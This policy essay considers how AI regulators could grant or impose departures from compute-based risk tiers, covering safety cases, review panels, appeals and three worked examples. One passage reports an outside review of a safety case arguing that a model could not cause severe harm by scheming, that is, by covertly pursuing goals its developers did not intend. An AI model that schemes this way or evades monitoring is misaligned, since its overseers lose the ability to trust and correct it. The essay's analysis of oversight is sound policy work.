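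The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Its safety chapter, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, lists most of these facts among the possible sources of such risk. The list also includes the danger of theft and the number, capacity and motivation of likely attackers. Signatories use the list to find risks, but the same facts can help show that a risk is small.

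If departures are justified by comparison with models already released, small increases in risk can add up from one release to the next. A model released under a departure should therefore never serve as the comparison for another departure.

The Code has a similar protection. A company may do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have completed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published, so a company cannot build a chain of lightly tested models, each justified by comparison with the one before.

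A developer's statement about what its model is for should not count by itself. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers of access in which a declared purpose can never lower the tier that a model's capability requires. A promise to serve only hospitals should count to the extent that the developer checks who logs in. If the developer plans to publish the weights, its safeguards should count only if they survive fine-tuning meant to remove them. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 in computing.

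Commercial urgency should not count in deciding on a departure. Almost every developer wants to release its model sooner, so urgency does not help distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. The regulator can deal with costly delays by meeting its own deadlines. Officials should also disregard whether they like the company, dislike its politics or face it in court. A history of hiding test results should count, because it affects how far reviewers can trust the company's evidence.

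### Who has to prove what

The developer should have to prove that its model deserves a downward departure. How much proof the regulator should demand depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *D* the loss from holding back a harmless one. Approval is worthwhile if:

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *D*, or *p* < *D*/(*L* + *D*)

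If *L* is 100 and *D* is 2, the regulator should approve only when *p*, the chance of danger, is below about 2%. If the developer hosts the model and could withdraw it after a tenth of the harm, *L* falls to 10 and the limit rises to about 17%. Nobody can estimate *p* this precisely for a real model, but the comparison supports demanding much stronger proof before a developer publishes weights than before it hosts a model.

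The regulator should bear the burden of proof for an upward departure, since the developer has stayed below the published thresholds. It should have to show a credible route to severe harm and evidence that the model makes that route easier. It should not have to show that an attack is imminent, which the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would require of the government. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

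### Safety cases as evidence

A developer could make its argument in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases have become more prominent in company policies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of the risk that remains after safeguards.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope describes the system, its users and the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough", for example as less than a 1-in-10-million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, which suits an application for leniency.

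Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on capability thresholds instead of numerical limits. The simplest argument in a safety case is that the model is unable to cause serious harm. If the model is capable of serious harm, the developer has to argue instead that outside controls prevent it, that the model reliably avoids causing it, or that other AI systems have verified the model's safety. Developers have reasonably good methods for supporting only the argument from inability. A departure for a dangerous model therefore needs a narrow scope.

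Buhl and colleagues also give six conditions under which safety cases are preferable to precise rules.

| Condition | Why it favours safety cases |
|---|---|
| Experts do not know which precise actions reduce the risk enough | A rule could lock in inadequate or unnecessary practices |
| Changing a rule is slow and difficult | The rule is more likely to become outdated |
| Developers know much more than regulators | Developers can identify adequate practices more efficiently |
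| The activity poses a high risk | Higher compliance costs are more likely to be worthwhile |
| The law covers few developers | Total costs are lower, and reviews can be faster and more thorough |
| Those developers can afford the costs | The expense and legal uncertainty do less damage |

They conclude that the frontier AI industry favours safety cases, although they call high risk only "possible" because experts disagree about it. The last condition often fails for universities and small companies. A procedure that relies on long technical documents also favours firms that can pay lawyers and engineers to write them. The regulator could reduce this advantage with a short standard form, published examples of successful applications, and free testing for small developers, although large companies would still be better at presenting their evidence.

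A more serious weakness is that the developer writes the argument for its own product. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

Six outside reviewers found gaps in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The company had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

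The reviewers doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital led to 45 minutes of mistaken orders that cost more than $460 million. Both accidents happened because a change reached an important system and ordinary checks failed. CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe financial harm.

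The reviewers also could not tell which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees might use the model, or whether the safety case had influenced its release. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and publishing its tests, which made these problems easier to find.

A regulator should reject a safety case that does not specify the exact system, its users, the decision it supports, how long the argument holds and what would invalidate it. The developer should also list the ways people might misuse the model. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not do this systematically. The regulator could pay an independent group to write what Buhl and colleagues call a "risk case", an argument that the model is dangerous, so that reviewers would have two competing accounts of the same evidence.

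### Who decides

Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign models to tiers. Developers can do it quickly, but nobody independent checks the result. Legislators can set thresholds with legal authority, but these are crude and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent evaluation body, which also makes sense for departures. A panel of five experts with fixed terms could decide each case after technical staff had tested the model and published a recommendation. Members should have no financial interest in any frontier developer, and ministers should have no power to overrule them in a particular case.

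The regulator may lack the experts it needs. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, so 30 similar reviews a year would occupy only ten people full-time, but they would need skills for which AI companies pay very well. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter call for the EU's AI safety unit to have 100 staff, offer much higher pay and recruit actively. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new review body could start by only giving advice, then gain the power to decide as it builds expertise.

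One proposal for international limits on AI training deliberately makes exceptions hard to get. It would set two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, inspectors would oversee the training run and could pause it if they saw evidence of danger. Above the higher one, nobody could train a model unless a supermajority of an international board of experts found the case for its safety convincing and the representatives of all participating states also agreed.

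The limits would rise a little every day, on a published schedule, to avoid a sudden jump in capability at the end of a pause. The board could quickly lower them if a discovery made training more efficient. The count would include the computation behind any base model and any model that generated training data, so a developer could not get around the limits by fine-tuning or distilling a model.

Unanimity is hard to reach. If each of ten states independently agreed to 90% of applications, all ten would agree to only about 35%. One government could also block a run for reasons unrelated to safety. These drawbacks may be acceptable if a mistake could cause irreversible harm in every country, but they would be excessive for a hosted translation service. A five-member national panel could use a milder rule, requiring three votes to approve a hosted release and four to let a developer publish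 the weights of a restricted model.

### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

The panel should decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Six full-time reviewers could do four person-months of work in about three weeks if they divided it efficiently. Thirty days is still a long time in an industry where leading companies are only a few months apart, so early applications matter.

If the panel misses the deadline for a downward departure, the model should stay in its tier. If release became the default once the government's time ran out, as De Mooy proposes, an overworked regulator would approve models that nobody had finished examining. The developer should be able to ask an appeal body to order a decision within a week. A temporary hold on a model below the capability thresholds should lapse after 14 days, so that officials cannot keep the model off the market by doing nothing.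 The panel should be able to extend the hold once, for 30 days, if it gives written reasons.

ACUS recommends treating similar parties alike and publishing the standards, the duration of each exception and a written explanation, as far as the law and concerns such as privacy allow. For an AI model, the panel could withhold test questions, details of software flaws and the security arrangements for the weights, but it should still publish the grounds, votes, conditions and expiry date. An independent inspector with a security clearance could check that each redaction protects security rather than just hiding a weak argument.

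Published reasons also make political favours easier to detect. A public record of every meeting between a developer and the officials handling its application would help too. A government determined to reward its friends could still do so, but it would have to leave evidence or break the rules openly.

A developer should be able to appeal against a refusal or a condition, and a person who referred a model should be able to appeal against a decision to take no action. The appeal body would check within 14 days whether the panel had considered the evidence and applied its published standards, without repeating the tests. Existing restrictions should remain during the appeal, because a model's weights cannot be retrieved once they are released.

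### Expiry and changes to the threshold

Every departure should expire after a fixed period of at most a year, or sooner if its assumptions fail. In Buhl and colleagues' example, a safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and software, and for further training with up to 10% of the original compute. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer needs a new safety case. The discovery of a new way around the safeguards could also require the developer to update the safety case. The regulator should be able to suspend a departure for a hosted model immediately and hear the developer's objections afterwards.

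The EU's Code allows more time when a reference model loses its status as safe. The company then has six months to find another or complete the testing it skipped. That may be reasonable for paperwork, but it is too long if the model lost its status because people were using it to plan attacks.

Exceptions can become so common that a rule no longer describes how the regulator decides cases, as happened with the NRC's fire rules. ACUS advises agencies to consider revising a regulation after approving many similar exceptions. An AI law could go further by giving the regulator 90 days to propose a new threshold, or explain why the current one should stay, whenever the panel grants three departures on the same ground within a year. Repeated upward departures would trigger the same duty.

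The Code's chairs drafted its safety chapter on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. They ask the European Commission to provide a fast way to contest the presumption of systemic risk and to update the threshold. The updates are essential because 200 reviews of four person-months each would occupy about 67 people full-time for a year.

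A common exception can also become a rule of its own, so that a panel doesn't have to hear the same argument repeatedly. *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains large, medium and small versions of a model together. If the company can demonstrate that the largest is safe and uses similar safeguards for the other two, the "safer model" clause can reduce its work on them.

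### Three models

A company trains a translation model for 300 languages with 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which puts it in the restricted tier. The company wants to offer the model to everyone, without identity checks. Outside testers give the model programming tools and try many kinds of prompt, but it fails all 200 attempts at the simulated attack. The testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 1.5%, well below the 10% line. On biology tests, it does no better than a small model that is already free to download.

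The panel approves, but only for a hosted service. A model this large may have learned much more from its training text than its translations show, and someone with the weights could fine-tune it for another purpose. The company would have to show that such fine-tuning also fails before publishing the weights.

A university group trains a biological-design model with about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the compute threshold, and plans to publish the weights. A researcher who has tried an early version reports that it seems unusually good at predicting which changes would make a virus more harmful. The regulator pauses the release and pays for tests on harmless proteins, since the group cannot afford them. In those tests, the model predicts the effects of changes far better than any public tool.

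The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough to create a biological threat, because an attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. This is less reassuring for a design tool, because its most capable users already have laboratories. Toh and Jain would put such a model in a higher tier based on its field alone. That rule is simpler, but it would also put many harmless research tools in the higher tier. The panel moves this model up because of its test results.

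The third model succeeds in 60% of simulated attacks. Its developer wants to give a version without the usual classifiers to 40 vetted organisations, including hospitals, electricity companies and maintainers of widely used software. The classifiers would block much of their work on finding and repairing flaws. The developer argues that identity checks and monitoring will prevent misuse. In the first trial, the monitors catch 19 of 20 simulated misuse attempts within an hour. That is 95%, but the confidence interval is about 75% to almost 100%, so the panel asks for a larger trial. The monitors then catch 96 of 100, with an interval of 90% to 99%.

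The panel approves access for 90 days. Open-weight models have recently taken six to seven months to match the best closed ones at cyberattacks, so the defenders would probably have time to repair many flaws before attackers could download an equivalent. Any organisation that meets the published criteria may apply to join, which prevents the developer or the government from reserving the model for organisations they favour.

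| Model | Decision | Main conditions | Evidence that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Down: open to the public as a hosted service | No fine-tuning by customers; new tests after a year or significant further training | Users or testers get it to succeed in more than 5% of simulated attacks |
| Biological design | Up: hosted access for verified laboratories, with screened requests | No publication of the weights; public funding for hosting; review after six months | Blind tests find no advantage over public tools, or retraining without the virus data removes the ability |
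| Cyber | Down: no classifiers for vetted defenders | Work only on systems they are authorised to test; full logs; strong protection for the weights; 90-day limit | A stolen account goes unnoticed, monitors miss more attempts than in the trial, or defenders repair few flaws |

The 5% figure for the translation model is half the law's cut-off, to leave room for attackers who are better at using the model than the testers are. The biological decision could also be wrong if the regulator compared the model with too few public tools, and the university could point this out in its appeal.

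### Alternatives to exceptions

Lawmakers could add more tiers instead of considering requests for exceptions. Toh and Jain use three tiers, with further divisions inside the middle one, and assign each model to the highest tier that any of four measures indicates: capability, autonomy, field of use, and intended use together with demonstrated safety. More tiers would help with differences between models that lawmakers can foresee. For example, biological-design models could have a separate tier.

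Using the highest of several measures also produces more false alarms. If each of four independent measures wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, together they would flag about 19%. Toh and Jain let compute raise a model's tier but not lower it, so the translation model would stay in too high a tier as long as compute was one of the measures.

Frequent updating is better for problems that affect many models at once. Heim and Koessler want regulators to update compute thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes. The Code's chairs suggest reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow 16-fold in two years. But even monthly updates would not help the cyber defenders, because their case depends on who gets the model, not on where the threshold is set.

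A regulator could also abandon the thresholds and test every model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that predictably pose no risk. Referrals cost much less, because the regulator examines a small model only when someone has a specific reason to suspect it.

Allowing only upward departures is the most attractive alternative. Companies would have nothing to gain from lobbying for leniency, and the regulator could concentrate on the dangerous models that the threshold misses. Toh and Jain's system comes close, since it provisionally places a model one tier higher until its developer supplies the evidence of safety. But the translation service would stay restricted until lawmakers changed the compute line, and hospitals would not get the cyber model in a form they could use. Developers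 with a good case might also start choosing test settings that kept their models below the line.

A new regulator with few experts could reasonably begin with upward departures and allow downward ones only for hosted models that it can withdraw quickly. This would give it experience with cases where its mistakes are easier to correct. It should consider exceptions for published weights only after outsiders have been able to compare its early decisions with what the models later did.
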